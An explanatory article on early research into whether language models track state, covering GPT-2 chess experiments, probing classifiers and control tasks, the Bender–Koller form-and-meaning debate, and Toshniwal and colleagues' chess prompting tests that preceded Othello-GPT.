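# Before Othello-GPT: early tests of state tracking in chess and text language models

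## What state tracking is and how a trained model is tested for it

State tracking is the task of keeping an up-to-date account of a situation from a sequence of events that change it, as someone does when following a chess game by telephone. In 2021 two research groups published tests of whether language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, can do this. One group trained models on lists of chess moves and prompted them for the locations of the pieces. The other looked inside text models as they processed short texts about beakers, chests and keys. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, built on both. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model's internal computations encode the board.

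### One example from a text and one from chess

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses the example of a text about a room with a chest that holds a key. The next sentence is "You pick up the key." You now have the key, and the chest is empty. The sentence doesn't mention the chest, but both facts limit what can sensibly follow. You could then use the key, but you couldn't take an apple out of the chest. A thing's entity state is its current properties and relations in the text, such as the chest being empty.

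In chess, the situation is the board state, meaning which piece, if any, stands on each square after a given list of moves. Players name each of the 64 squares by its column, lettered a to h from White's left, and its row, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. For example, one of White's bishops starts on f1.

Standard algebraic notation (SAN), which players use, gives the piece type and the ending square, so this bishop's move from f1 to b5 is written Bb5. Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation gives the starting and ending squares, so the same move is written f1b5. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses a game that begins as follows.

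- UCI: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5
- SAN: e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6 Bb5

The UCI line doesn't show that a bishop made the last move. To work that out, a reader has to know the starting position and check that no earlier move touched f1. The reader also needs the first move, in which a pawn left e2 and opened the bishop's path. SAN gives the piece type but usually omits the square the piece came from.

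### What a language model computes

A language model receives a text split into tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The chess models of Toshniwal and colleagues have a vocabulary of 77 tokens, including one for each square, and an ordinary move in UCI notation uses two tokens. In the plain version of this training, the model gets neither a picture of the board nor the rules.

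Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer computes a new vector for each position in the text, using attention to bring in information from other positions. These new vectors are the model's activations. The chess models have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so 100 tokens produce 1,200 such vectors. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the top layer's vector at the last position.

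Where a model can represent an entity's state depends on whether its attention is causal or bidirectional. In a causal model, such as Othello-GPT or the chess models, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. In a bidirectional encoder, each position has access to the whole text. BART and T5, the text models that Li, Nye and Andreas examined, contain such an encoder. In a causal model, the vector at the word "chest" in the opening description of the room cannot reflect the later theft of the key. In a bidirectional encoder, the vector at the same word may already encode that the chest ends up empty.

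### Testing a model by its answers

The simplest test gives the model a text or a move list and checks whether the next token it predicts fits the resulting situation. Chess suits this test because a program can check each answer against the rules. Toshniwal and colleagues also made sure that none of the game beginnings in their tests appeared in the training data, so the model could not answer by recalling a whole game.

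Correct answers don't show how a model arrived at them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss this problem in terms of the distinction between performance and competence. In their example, the language model GPT-3 scored about as well as nine-year-old children on stories about false beliefs, but small changes to the stories lowered its scores considerably. A failure also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the capacity being tested. A chess model that outputs an illegal move may have lost track of a piece, or it may be tracking the board correctly but applying the wrong rules of movement.

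A model's method can be very different from the one its correct answers suggest. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which things move in and out of places. They found no running account that the models updated with each event. Instead, the models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear. For removals, the models relied on a crude suppression signal. The researchers predicted specific errors from this signal and then observed them.

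### Decoding the activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the general scheme. Researchers run the original model on an input *x* and record its activations *h* at some layer. They then train the probe to map *h* to a property *z*, such as the content of square f1, while keeping the original model's weights frozen. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on examples it did not train on.

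A linear probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*). It takes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, for example softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden layer lets the probe compute combinations that no single weighted sum can express.

That extra power can also make a probe's results misleading. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the entire input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. This objection applies to board games because the list of moves determines the board position. A probe that had learned to replay the game could work out the board from activations that stored only the moves.

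A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison. The lowest baseline is the accuracy from always guessing the most common answer. A higher one comes from probing a randomly initialised network with the same architecture, because even without training, its activations preserve a good deal of information about the input tokens that a probe can use.

Hewitt and Liang added the control task. In their real task, a probe labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a text model older than BART and T5. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. Since nothing about English predicts these labels, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

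| Activations from | Linear probe, accuracy (%) | Linear probe, selectivity | Nonlinear probe, accuracy (%) | Nonlinear probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The untrained network almost matches the trained one on accuracy alone. At the first layer, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy on real labels from 97.2 to 97.3 percent, and accuracy on random labels from 71.2 to 92.8 percent. Nonlinear probes can still be useful. They were more accurate than linear probes on a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, and some of that information may not be available to a linear probe.

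Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to the design of control tasks. A control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solver only memorises, and the task hardly resembles language. They also hold that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. A complex probe is the right choice for testing whether information is present, and a simple one for testing whether it is easy to extract. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and carry over less clearly to whole sentences. A board state depends on the whole move list, so the experiments on state tracking rely on untrained networks and similar baselines.

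Even a well-controlled probe establishes only a correlation. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the original model was trained on. A probe also finds only what its designers chose to look for, so failing to find the board in one format does not rule out that the model represents it in another.

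### Changing the activations

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information that a probe decodes. Researchers alter the activations during a run, let the model finish, and compare the output with a prediction. For example, if a probe decodes a bishop on f1, the researchers shift the activations until it decodes an empty square, then check whether the model still gives high probability to moves from f1. The logic comes from the philosophy of science. As Millière and Buckner explain, X counts as a direct cause of Y if some change to X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y or its probability.

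The first results with text models were mixed. According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust activations that encode whether a subject is singular or plural, and their model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed grammatical properties from the activations and found that a property could be easy to decode but matter little to the model's predictions.

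A null result is hard to interpret because a model may hold the same information in several places. Li, Hopkins and colleagues expected a change at a single layer of Othello-GPT to have little effect, since later layers also use activations that the change did not alter. A positive result is stronger evidence, at least for the cases tested. But it does not show how the model computed the state, and the altered activations may be unlike any that occur in an ordinary run.

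### The dispute over form and meaning

Much of the interest in these tests came from an argument about what a system can learn from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. Intents are about something outside language. A language model trains only on the expressions, and Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation.

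Their best-known example is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It gets good at predicting replies, and one day it cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. Small talk goes well. Then the other speaker describes how to build a coconut catapult, and later asks how to fend off a bear using only some sticks. The octopus has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it can only return phrases that followed similar messages before. They argue that more eavesdropping would not help, because people keep having new things they want to communicate. Their second example is a model trained only on Java code, without inputs or outputs, which has no information about what running a program does.

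Bender and Koller do consider an objection here. Real code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return, and a learner able to interpret them would have a partial link to meaning. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned this objection into mathematics in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They grant the learner an oracle that answers any question of the form "do *e* and *e′* have the same value in context *κ*?" The learner must turn each expression into a representation μ(*e*). It succeeds if a second procedure δ, without access to the oracle, can always decide equality from the representations and the context:

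⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e′* | *κ*⟧ if and only if δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e′*) | *κ*) is true.

Their first theorem shows that this kind of emulation is possible if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, as 2+6 does in arithmetic. To represent an expression *e*, the learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that is equal to *e* according to the oracle, and uses that string's position in the order. The search always ends, because *e* equals itself.

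The second theorem concerns expressions whose value depends on context. In one family of languages, a function returns whether *n* is smaller than a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. The learner has to determine for which *n* this function equals the constant True, but it can ask the oracle only finitely many questions. Let *q* be the largest *n* it asks about. Every answer is "equal" whether *M* is infinite or *q* + 1, so the learner forms the same representations for both languages, although they differ for every *n* above *q*. No finite set of questions is therefore enough for the whole family. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder. Their definition of success also allows no errors.

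Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) took a more open view in their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They found it far from obvious that models of this kind could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason to rule it out, and thought scepticism about future models might be premature.

A related charge is that language models store only surface statistics. Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe these as a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process behind the data, and they cite both Bender and Koller and Merrill and colleagues as sources of the broader doubt. The board-game experiments bear more directly on this charge than on the arguments in those two papers. If a model that receives only moves keeps an accurate board state and uses it, its training has produced more than a list of correlations between moves. Bender and Koller could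 accept that and still deny that the token f1 refers, for the model, to a square on a physical board. Merrill's second theorem does not rule out such a model either, because it requires an unbounded family of candidate languages, while chess has 64 squares and one set of rules. Li, Nye and Andreas present their text experiments as an empirical response to Bender and Koller, but they claim to find models of meaning only in a narrow sense, as representations of entities that researchers can query and manipulate.

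### The experiments by date

- 2020: the first language models trained on records of chess games.
- February 2021: Toshniwal and colleagues prompt chess models for the positions of pieces.
- June 2021: Li, Nye and Andreas probe BART and T5 for the states of beakers, chests and keys, and then alter the activations.
- August 2022: *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal's thesis, carries a training method from the chess work over to text.
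- October 2022: Li, Hopkins and colleagues publish Othello-GPT.
- May 2026: Tang and colleagues report that text models gather entity states at the last token.

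## The first language models trained on game records, 2020 to 2022

Early work on chess tested whether a program built to continue text could play the game at all, a simpler question than whether it could track where the pieces stand. The program was GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI introduced in 2019 in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. In most of the experiments below, researchers trained the finished model further on game records, which is known as fine-tuning, and then had it write new games.

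### A chess program made from GPT-2

The first well-known attempt to train a language model on game records began when Scott Alexander asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2, which had already learned to imitate poems and folk tunes, could learn chess from written games. Branwen passed the idea to Shawn Presser, who had a working program within a week. Alexander described this in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

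Presser used the 1.5-billion-parameter version and more than three million games by players with Elo ratings above 2000, which is strong club level. Training ran for 400,000 steps of six examples each and took 24 hours on 140 of Google's TPU chips. Each game was one line of text that gave the result, the players' ratings and the moves in SAN. When the program played, Presser prompted it with high ratings and a win for its own side, so that it would play like a strong player.

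Presser posted results as training went on. Early on, the model could play the openings but made an illegal move at around move 11. After a day it could get to move 14. Presser then wrote code that calculated the model's probability for every legal move and ignored everything else. With this filter, the games reached the endgame. The program still blundered in every game from about move 13, and Presser suspected that it was losing track of the board state.

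Alexander's own game against the program, which he won in 26 moves, contains a good example. On move 13 the program moved its queen to a5. In similar openings, a black queen on a5 often gives check to a white king on e1. But Alexander had castled two moves earlier and put his own queen on e1, with a clear diagonal to a5, so he took the black queen. The program's move was legal, but it seems to have repeated a common opening move in a position where it didn't work. One reader of the blog suggested another explanation, that a model that predicts how a game will continue may predict more bad moves after bad ones.

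Branwen thought the training format made the task very hard, because the model had to rebuild the position from the whole list of moves every time. Even MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is given the current position. Branwen suggested training GPT-2 on pairs of positions and moves instead. That might well have produced a better player, but it would have removed the need to rebuild the position from the moves, which later researchers wanted to test.

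Presser also mentioned a hobbyist who had apparently done the same thing a few months earlier, with a billion moves in a coordinate notation like UCI. That program seemed to reach move 40 without a blunder. It differed from Presser's in both data and notation, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

### Counting illegal moves

In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 30,000 steps. Their abstract gives 2.8 million training games, but their description of the data lists 2.19 million from the KingBase archive and 11,291 from a smaller one. The model generated about a thousand complete games per run without being given an opening.

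Their figures for legality are hard to interpret. In one place they report that 2 to 8 percent of the output failed because the play was not viable or contained illegal moves. In another they answer the question of whether the model makes illegal moves with "yes, 10%", without saying whether this is a share of games or of moves. The generated games averaged 67 moves. If one move in ten were illegal, and the errors were independent, the chance of a game without any would be 0.9⁶⁷, or less than one in a thousand, yet they count 971 new games as valid.

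A sample game in the paper suggests that "valid" may not have meant strictly legal. The game opens with five moves of the Najdorf Sicilian, a standard opening. On move 9 a white rook captures on e6, although White's rooks are on a1 and f1 and neither can reach that square. On move 18 a pawn on the a-file captures on the same file, although pawns can only capture diagonally. For live games against people, the program used a chess library to filter out illegal moves, which were about 10 percent of moves according to the paper.

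Noever and colleagues themselves raised the objection that a Markov chain, which picks each move according to how often it has followed the previous few moves, might also produce games that convince a casual observer. They did not run one for comparison.

Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, gave a much lower figure, 503 illegal moves out of 156,316, or 0.32 percent. They converted about 23,000 games into English sentences such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4" and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on them. The model then wrote passages of 100 characters, and a program checked every move against the rules for that type of piece. As they describe it, the check tests only geometry, so a rook that slides from a1 to a8 passes even if there is a pawn in the way or no rook on a1. The errors fit that description. A bishop move changes both row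 and column, while a rook move changes only one, and after training on only 50,000 lines of text, the model got 63 percent of bishop moves wrong but just 0.06 percent of rook moves.

They also claimed that the model had an accurate latent representation of the chessboard. To show this, they drew a network in which every square was a node and every generated move a link, and let a layout program pull linked squares together. The resulting map looked roughly like a chessboard. But they built it from the model's output and never examined its activations. A list of moves from human games should produce a similar map, since most moves are short. The map also doesn't show board state, meaning which pieces are on which squares. It shows only which squares are neighbours, which stays the same all game.

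The same three researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on 56,638 championship games of Go in *The Go Transformer* (Ciolino, Kalin and Noever, 2020). They found that most of the model's coherent opening play lasted 30 to 50 moves. They judged this by looking at the boards and did not count illegal moves. Go would be a weak test of legality anyway, because a player may place a stone on almost any empty point.

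Othello is stricter, since every move has to trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. Noever and Noever (2022), in *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)*, fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 20,000 championship games in July 2022, three months before Othello-GPT. The longest game it generated reached 43 of 60 moves before an illegal one. GPT-3, OpenAI's larger successor to GPT-2, reached move 27 at best when prompted without fine-tuning. The illegal moves either put a disc on an occupied square or trapped no discs. These are the best results from a great many games, and the paper's range for the fine-tuned model starts at 13 percent of a game, so they are weak evidence of how the model usually performed.

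### More games, larger models and perplexity

*Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* (Stöckl, 2021) made a far more careful measurement, comparing the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 after fine-tuning on 99,604, 577,202 or 2,163,417 games from the chess server Lichess. The training text contained only the moves, in standard algebraic notation (SAN). Before fine-tuning, Stöckl checked whether GPT-2 had already learned chess from the web. Given a game that began e4 d5, the small version soon produced "e9", a square that doesn't exist. The larger versions wrote better notation but no correct moves.

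For each fine-tuned model, Stöckl counted the legal moves it generated before its first illegal one and averaged the count over many games. If every move had the same chance *q* of being legal, the average would be *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 9 moves when *q* is 90 percent and 99 moves when *q* is 99 percent. Real models get worse as the game gets longer, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Stöckl chose the models' moves by top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.92, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 92 percent of the probability. The models therefore did not always play their most probable move, and a good score requires most of their likely alternatives to be legal too. The three tests differ in where the games start.

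| Starting point | Games generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five common openings, after one move by each side | 25 | The smallest data set gave clearly shorter legal runs; the medium model with 577,202 games did best |
| Positions after ten moves of real games outside the training data | 100 | More training games helped every model; model size made no difference |
| A position after ten random moves | 100 | Only a few legal moves on average; more games helped, and size mattered little |

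Common openings appear in many training games, so a model can handle them largely from memory. After ten moves, real games increasingly reach positions that appear in no training game. Random moves lead to positions unlike those in human games, so memory is almost useless. However, Stöckl's results for random moves describe 100 games from one position, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

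The finding about model size is also limited to comparisons at equal training time. Stöckl plotted the scores against hours of training on the graphics processors. A large model needs more time for each game, so after the same number of hours it has seen fewer games than a small one. Extra parameters brought no clear gain in this comparison, but the result could be different with unlimited time. The large model took so long on the biggest data set that there are no results for that combination.

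The usual measures of a language model would have given the wrong ranking. One of them is perplexity, which for *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(actual token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every actual token a probability of 100 percent. In Stöckl's runs, the models with the fewest training games improved fastest in both perplexity and accuracy at predicting moves, but they were the worst at making legal moves. Noever and colleagues had seen something similar but did not follow it up. Their model reached a loss (the average in the exponent above) below 0.1 on the archive of 11,291 games, compared with 0.72 on the much larger one.

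Memorisation is the likely reason, since in the same number of hours a model goes over a small collection many more times. Stöckl leaves unclear whether the accuracy and perplexity come from the training games or from separate ones, and on training games memorisation would produce exactly this pattern. Perplexity also has a more basic weakness as a test of the rules, because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the move the player made. Two models that both give that move 40 percent have the same perplexity on it, even if one spreads the remaining 60 percent over legal moves and the other puts it on illegal ones.

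### Stöckl's look at the neurons

About a year before Othello-GPT, Stöckl also studied how the models stored what they had learned, and claims in the abstract that they store information about the board state in groups of neurons. If the method supports this claim, the study is the first evidence of a chess model representing the board internally.

Each layer of a transformer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and the neurons are the units inside the feed-forward network. Stöckl examined them with Ecco, a software library for inspecting language models. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they are so numerous, fire rarely and often duplicate each other, as Ecco's *NMF* page explains. The library therefore sorts them into groups by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It starts from a table *A* with a row for every neuron and a column for every token, and approximates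 it as

*A* ≈ *WH*, where *W* and *H* contain no negative numbers.

*W* gives each neuron's share in a small number of groups, and *H* gives each group's activity at each token. NMF only finds neurons that tend to be active at the same time, and it receives no information about the board.

Stöckl applied this to two positions. The first came from an opening and had only one legal move. One of four groups of neurons was active on the parts of the text that give the row, another on the parts that give the column and the piece, and the other two at the start or the end of the sequence. The second position came from the middle of a famous game and showed the same division. Stöckl concluded that the model stores row, column and piece type in different groups of neurons and in this way organises the information it needs to represent the board.

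That conclusion goes well beyond the observation. In SAN, the row is always a digit, and the column and the piece are letters. One group of neurons that responds to digits and another that responds to letters would produce the same pattern, even in a model that did not track where the pieces are. Stöckl did not run the analysis on an untrained network, or on GPT-2 before the chess training, which could have shown whether the groups had anything to do with chess. He also trained no probe to read the content of a square and altered no activations. It would have helped to compare two games that end with the same written move but leave different pieces on the board. If a group stored the board state, its activity at that move should differ between the games.

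In the middlegame position, the model favoured capturing with a rook or queen on the d-file, where the last capture had taken place, but no such move was legal. Stöckl attributed this to a faulty representation of the board in the neurons, but the only evidence for that fault is the illegal move. A rule of thumb such as "take back where the opponent has just taken" would lead to the same error without any representation of the board. Stöckl also measured how much each earlier move influenced the next one. The latest moves had the most influence, but nearly the whole sequence had some effect. A model that tracks the board would need to use earlier moves in this way, but a model that matches long patterns of moves might too.

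### What follows from legal play

A model that makes legal moves in unfamiliar positions can't be reciting stored games, so it must work out at least something about the position from the preceding moves. Luck doesn't explain the legal moves either, since Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT chose an illegal move 93.29 percent of the time before training.

It is much harder to say how much of the position the model has to work out. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical middlegame, and a test of legality accepts any of them. A model that knew very little about the other pieces could do well for a while by moving a knight from g1 to f3 and back, provided it noticed checks and the few other things that could interfere. Human games offer plenty of less obvious shortcuts, because players recapture, castle and bring out their pieces in familiar patterns. Stöckl's models may have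 scored low after random moves because they relied on such patterns, or because they could track pieces only in games that resembled their training data. Stöckl notes that strong human players also remember typical positions easily and have trouble with random ones.

Even perfectly legal play would not show whether a model tracks the whole board, since a model that works out only the squares it needs for its next move could produce the same games as one that tracks all 64. Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine the inside of their models either, but they ran a narrower test, using prompts that required the location of a particular piece.

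## Asking a chess model where the pieces stand

A model tested on legal play can keep moving the few pieces whose positions it tracks well. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues prevented this in *Learning Chess Blindfolded* (February 2021), published at AAAI in 2022 as *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They chose the piece by writing the start of the next move, and the model had to complete the move.

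Toshniwal and colleagues trained their models from scratch, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 but not its trained weights, so the models could learn chess only from the training games. These came from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million games. Removing duplicates and very short or long games left about 2.5 million, from which the researchers drew 200,000 for training. They also trained models on 15,000 and 50,000 of these games, and set aside another 50,000 games for the test prompts.

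### Half a move as a prompt

After the six moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White has pawns on d4 and e4 and a knight on f3. Black has pawns on e5 and h6 and a knight on c6. Every other piece is on its original square, and it is White's turn.

A UCI move consists of two tokens, the starting square and the ending square, so the researchers can add only the token f1 to the list of moves. In the training games, the ending square always comes directly after the starting square, so the model's most probable next token is its prediction of where the piece on f1 will go. That piece is a bishop, which can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6.

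A wrong answer can give a clue to what went wrong. A rook or queen on f1 could move to the empty square g1, but a bishop could not, so a model that answers g1 may be tracking the wrong type of piece on f1. The square g2 is on the bishop's diagonal, but White's own pawn stands there, so a model that answers g2 may have lost track of the pawn. Toshniwal and colleagues offer both readings only as possibilities. A model that answers g2 could also be tracking the pawn correctly but have failed to learn that players cannot capture their own pieces.

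The same method doesn't work with SAN. The moves would read e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6, and the unfinished move would be the letter B. But White has two bishops that can move, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the model should move. The one on c1 can go to d2, e3, f4 or g5, or capture the pawn on h6, so the letter B has ten legal continuations instead of five.

SAN also sometimes reveals information about the board. In the example, both white knights can reach d2, so a player has to write Nbd2 or Nfd2 to show which one moved. The player needs the board state to know that the extra letter is necessary. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, uses UCI for this reason. A UCI move consists of the start and end squares, plus a letter if a pawn promotes, which identify the move without reference to the board.

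UCI is not the better choice for every model. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), researchers trained an existing text model to play chess and found that it learned much better with SAN. They suggest that SAN was far more common in the model's earlier training text. Models trained from scratch have no prior exposure to either notation.

The full vocabulary has 77 tokens:

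- 64 squares
- 6 piece types: P for pawn, N for knight, B for bishop, R for rook, Q for queen and K for king
- 4 small letters (q, r, b, n) for the piece that a promoted pawn becomes
- 3 markers for the start of a game, the end of a game and padding

No token separates one move from the next. An early version of the models had one, but removing it did no harm and made training faster.

These tokens do not record every change to the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which uses the same notation, lists castling, check and checkmate among the events that UCI does not mark. When White castles kingside, the move is written e1g1, and the rook's move from h1 to f1 is not recorded. If the example continues f1b5 g8f6 e1g1 f8e7, a rook stands on f1, and the only legal completion of the prompt f1 is e1. But the last f1 in the list comes from the bishop's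 departure, which suggests that the square is empty.

### The four tasks

Prompts like f1 make up the ending-square task. In the starting-square task, the prompt is a piece type, and the model has to give a square where such a piece stands. After the six moves of the example, it is White's turn, so the prompt N should lead to f3 or b1, where White's knights stand. Because N is used for both colours, the model has to track whose turn it is, or it could wrongly give c6, where a black knight stands.

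Toshniwal and colleagues use each task in two versions. The "Actual" version takes its prompt from the move that the player made next in the real game, while the "Other" version takes it from any piece that could legally move. If the player's next move was f1b5, the example gives these prompts and answers:

| Task | Prompt | Exact answer | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | f1 | b5 | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
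| End-Other | f3 | none | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
| Start-Actual | B | f1 | f1, c1 |
| Start-Other | N | none | f3, b1 |

The "Other" prompts depart from the real game. A model might finish f1b5 correctly because bishops often go to b5 in such openings, but that pattern wouldn't help it complete a move for the knight on f3. The two versions also cover different mixes of pieces. The king accounts for about 13 percent of the End-Actual prompts and 33 percent of the End-Other prompts, so a difference in scores doesn't come only from using a real or an alternative move.

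The test positions come much later in the game than the example. The researchers used 1,000 game beginnings of 51 to 100 moves. They must have counted each player's turn as one move, because 150 moves by each side would take about 600 tokens. They kept only games of up to 150 moves so that each would fit into the model's window of 512 tokens. By this stage of a game, many pieces have moved several times or been captured. The researchers left out prompts for pawns, whose moves offer little variety.

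### Scoring an answer

Exact-move accuracy (ExM) is the share of prompts on which the model's top answer matches the move in the real game. It applies only to the "Actual" tasks. Legal-move accuracy (LgM) is the share on which the top answer is allowed by the rules. A model that answers c4 to the prompt f1 fails the exact-move test but passes the legal-move test.

Both measures use only the model's first choice. R-precision also takes its next choices into account. For a prompt with *R* correct answers,

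R-precision = (number of correct answers among the model's top *R*) / *R*.

The prompt f1 has five correct answers, so *R* is 5. If a model's five most probable tokens are b5, c4, e2, g2 and d3, in that order, four of them are legal and its R-precision is 4/5, or 80 percent. Its top answer, b5, is legal and matches the real move, so it passes both accuracy measures. If the model ranked g2 first, followed by the same four legal squares, its R-precision would still be 80 percent, but it would fail both accuracy measures. For the prompt N, *R* is 2, and a model whose top two answers are f3 and c6 would get 50 percent.

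R-precision is a strict measure for a model trained on human games. The missing square in the invented list is a6, where Black's pawn on b7 could take the bishop. Good players rarely make such a move, so the training games give a model little evidence that a6 is more likely than an illegal square. A low R-precision can reflect this gap in the training data rather than a failure to track the bishop.

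The measures also behave differently in the two kinds of task. At least about 72 percent of the Start-Actual prompts have only one correct answer, and on those prompts R-precision and legal-move accuracy are the same. This minimum follows from how well a program would do by choosing at random among the legal answers. It would match the real move on 86.0 percent of the Start-Actual prompts, compared with 19.6 percent of the End-Actual prompts. Because it would match at most half the time on prompts with two or more correct answers, it could average 86 percent only if most prompts had one.

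### Randomly annotated piece types

An answer to the prompt f1 depends on more than state tracking. The model must also have learned how bishops move, and its training biases it towards moves that a good player would choose. Toshniwal and colleagues wanted a prompt that tests more directly whether the model tracks where a piece is now. The starting-square task is closer to such a test, but plain UCI games never contain a piece letter such as N before a move, so a model trained on them hasn't learned to respond to the prompt.

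They solved this by adding piece types to some of the training moves, a method they call randomly annotated piece type (RAP).

1. For each move in a training game, the program inserts the piece type before the starting square with a fixed probability *p*. With *p* at 15 percent, the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 might become e2, e4, P, e7, e5, g1, f3.
2. The model trains as usual to predict every next token. After an inserted letter, the correct next token is the starting square of the move, so the model gets direct practice at the starting-square task.
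3. In the test, the researchers give the model a game beginning without any inserted letters.
4. They add one piece type at the end and take the model's most probable next token as its answer.

The inserted letters also give the model information about the board. In the sequence N, g1, f3, the N shows that the piece on g1 is a knight, which a model trained on plain UCI would have to infer. If 15 percent of moves include a letter, a game of 80 moves contains 12 of them on average. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this extra supervision to improve tracking in general, including on the ending-square task.

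The drawback is that the test histories contain no piece types, while almost every long training history contains some. If the program decides independently whether to annotate each move, the chance that 51 moves in a row stay unannotated is 0.85⁵¹, or about 1 in 4,000. The model therefore has to apply what it learned from annotated games to a kind of history that was rare in its training data.

A higher *p* gives the model more training on piece types but widens the mismatch. The researchers tried values of 5, 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent and compared them by perplexity on separate games in plain UCI. They blocked the piece-type tokens in the model's output for this comparison, because a RAP model would otherwise score worse for assigning probability to tokens that never appear in those games. The best value was 25 percent for the two smaller training sets and 15 percent for the largest.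 At 100 percent, the perplexity was too high to fit on their graph.

They also trained models with every piece type present in both training and test, a variant called AP, for "always piece type". The three designs could write the moves d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 like this:

| Notation | In training | In the test history |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UCI | d2, d4, h7, h6, f1, b5 | d2, d4, h7, h6, f1, b5 |
| UCI with RAP at 15 percent | d2, d4, h7, h6, B, f1, b5 | d2, d4, h7, h6, f1, b5 |
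| UCI with AP | P, d2, d4, P, h7, h6, B, f1, b5 | P, d2, d4, P, h7, h6, B, f1, b5 |

AP, which Toshniwal and colleagues call an "oracle" variant, has no mismatch but also makes the task easier. In the running example, White's last knight move in the AP history is N, g1, f3, so the model can find one of White's knights by looking up that move. A gap between RAP and AP may therefore come from the mismatch, the missing information, or both.

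### Why the researchers did not train probes

Toshniwal and colleagues gave two reasons against training a probe on the model's activations, the usual way to find out what a model represents. Researchers have to train a new probe for every property they want to test, which takes time. The probe's complexity can also affect the conclusion, a point for which the paper cites Pimentel and colleagues. A prompt needs no additional classifier, because the answer comes from the model's ordinary output.

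Toshniwal's thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, adds the two familiar objections that a successful probe may have learned the task itself and that the model may not use the information. It also criticizes earlier tests that relied on a model's answers. Many used sentences that researchers wrote by hand, which is expensive, and often had only a few hundred examples. An open question in ordinary language can also have reasonable answers missing from the answer key. Chess avoids both problems because a program can generate the prompts and list every legal answer.

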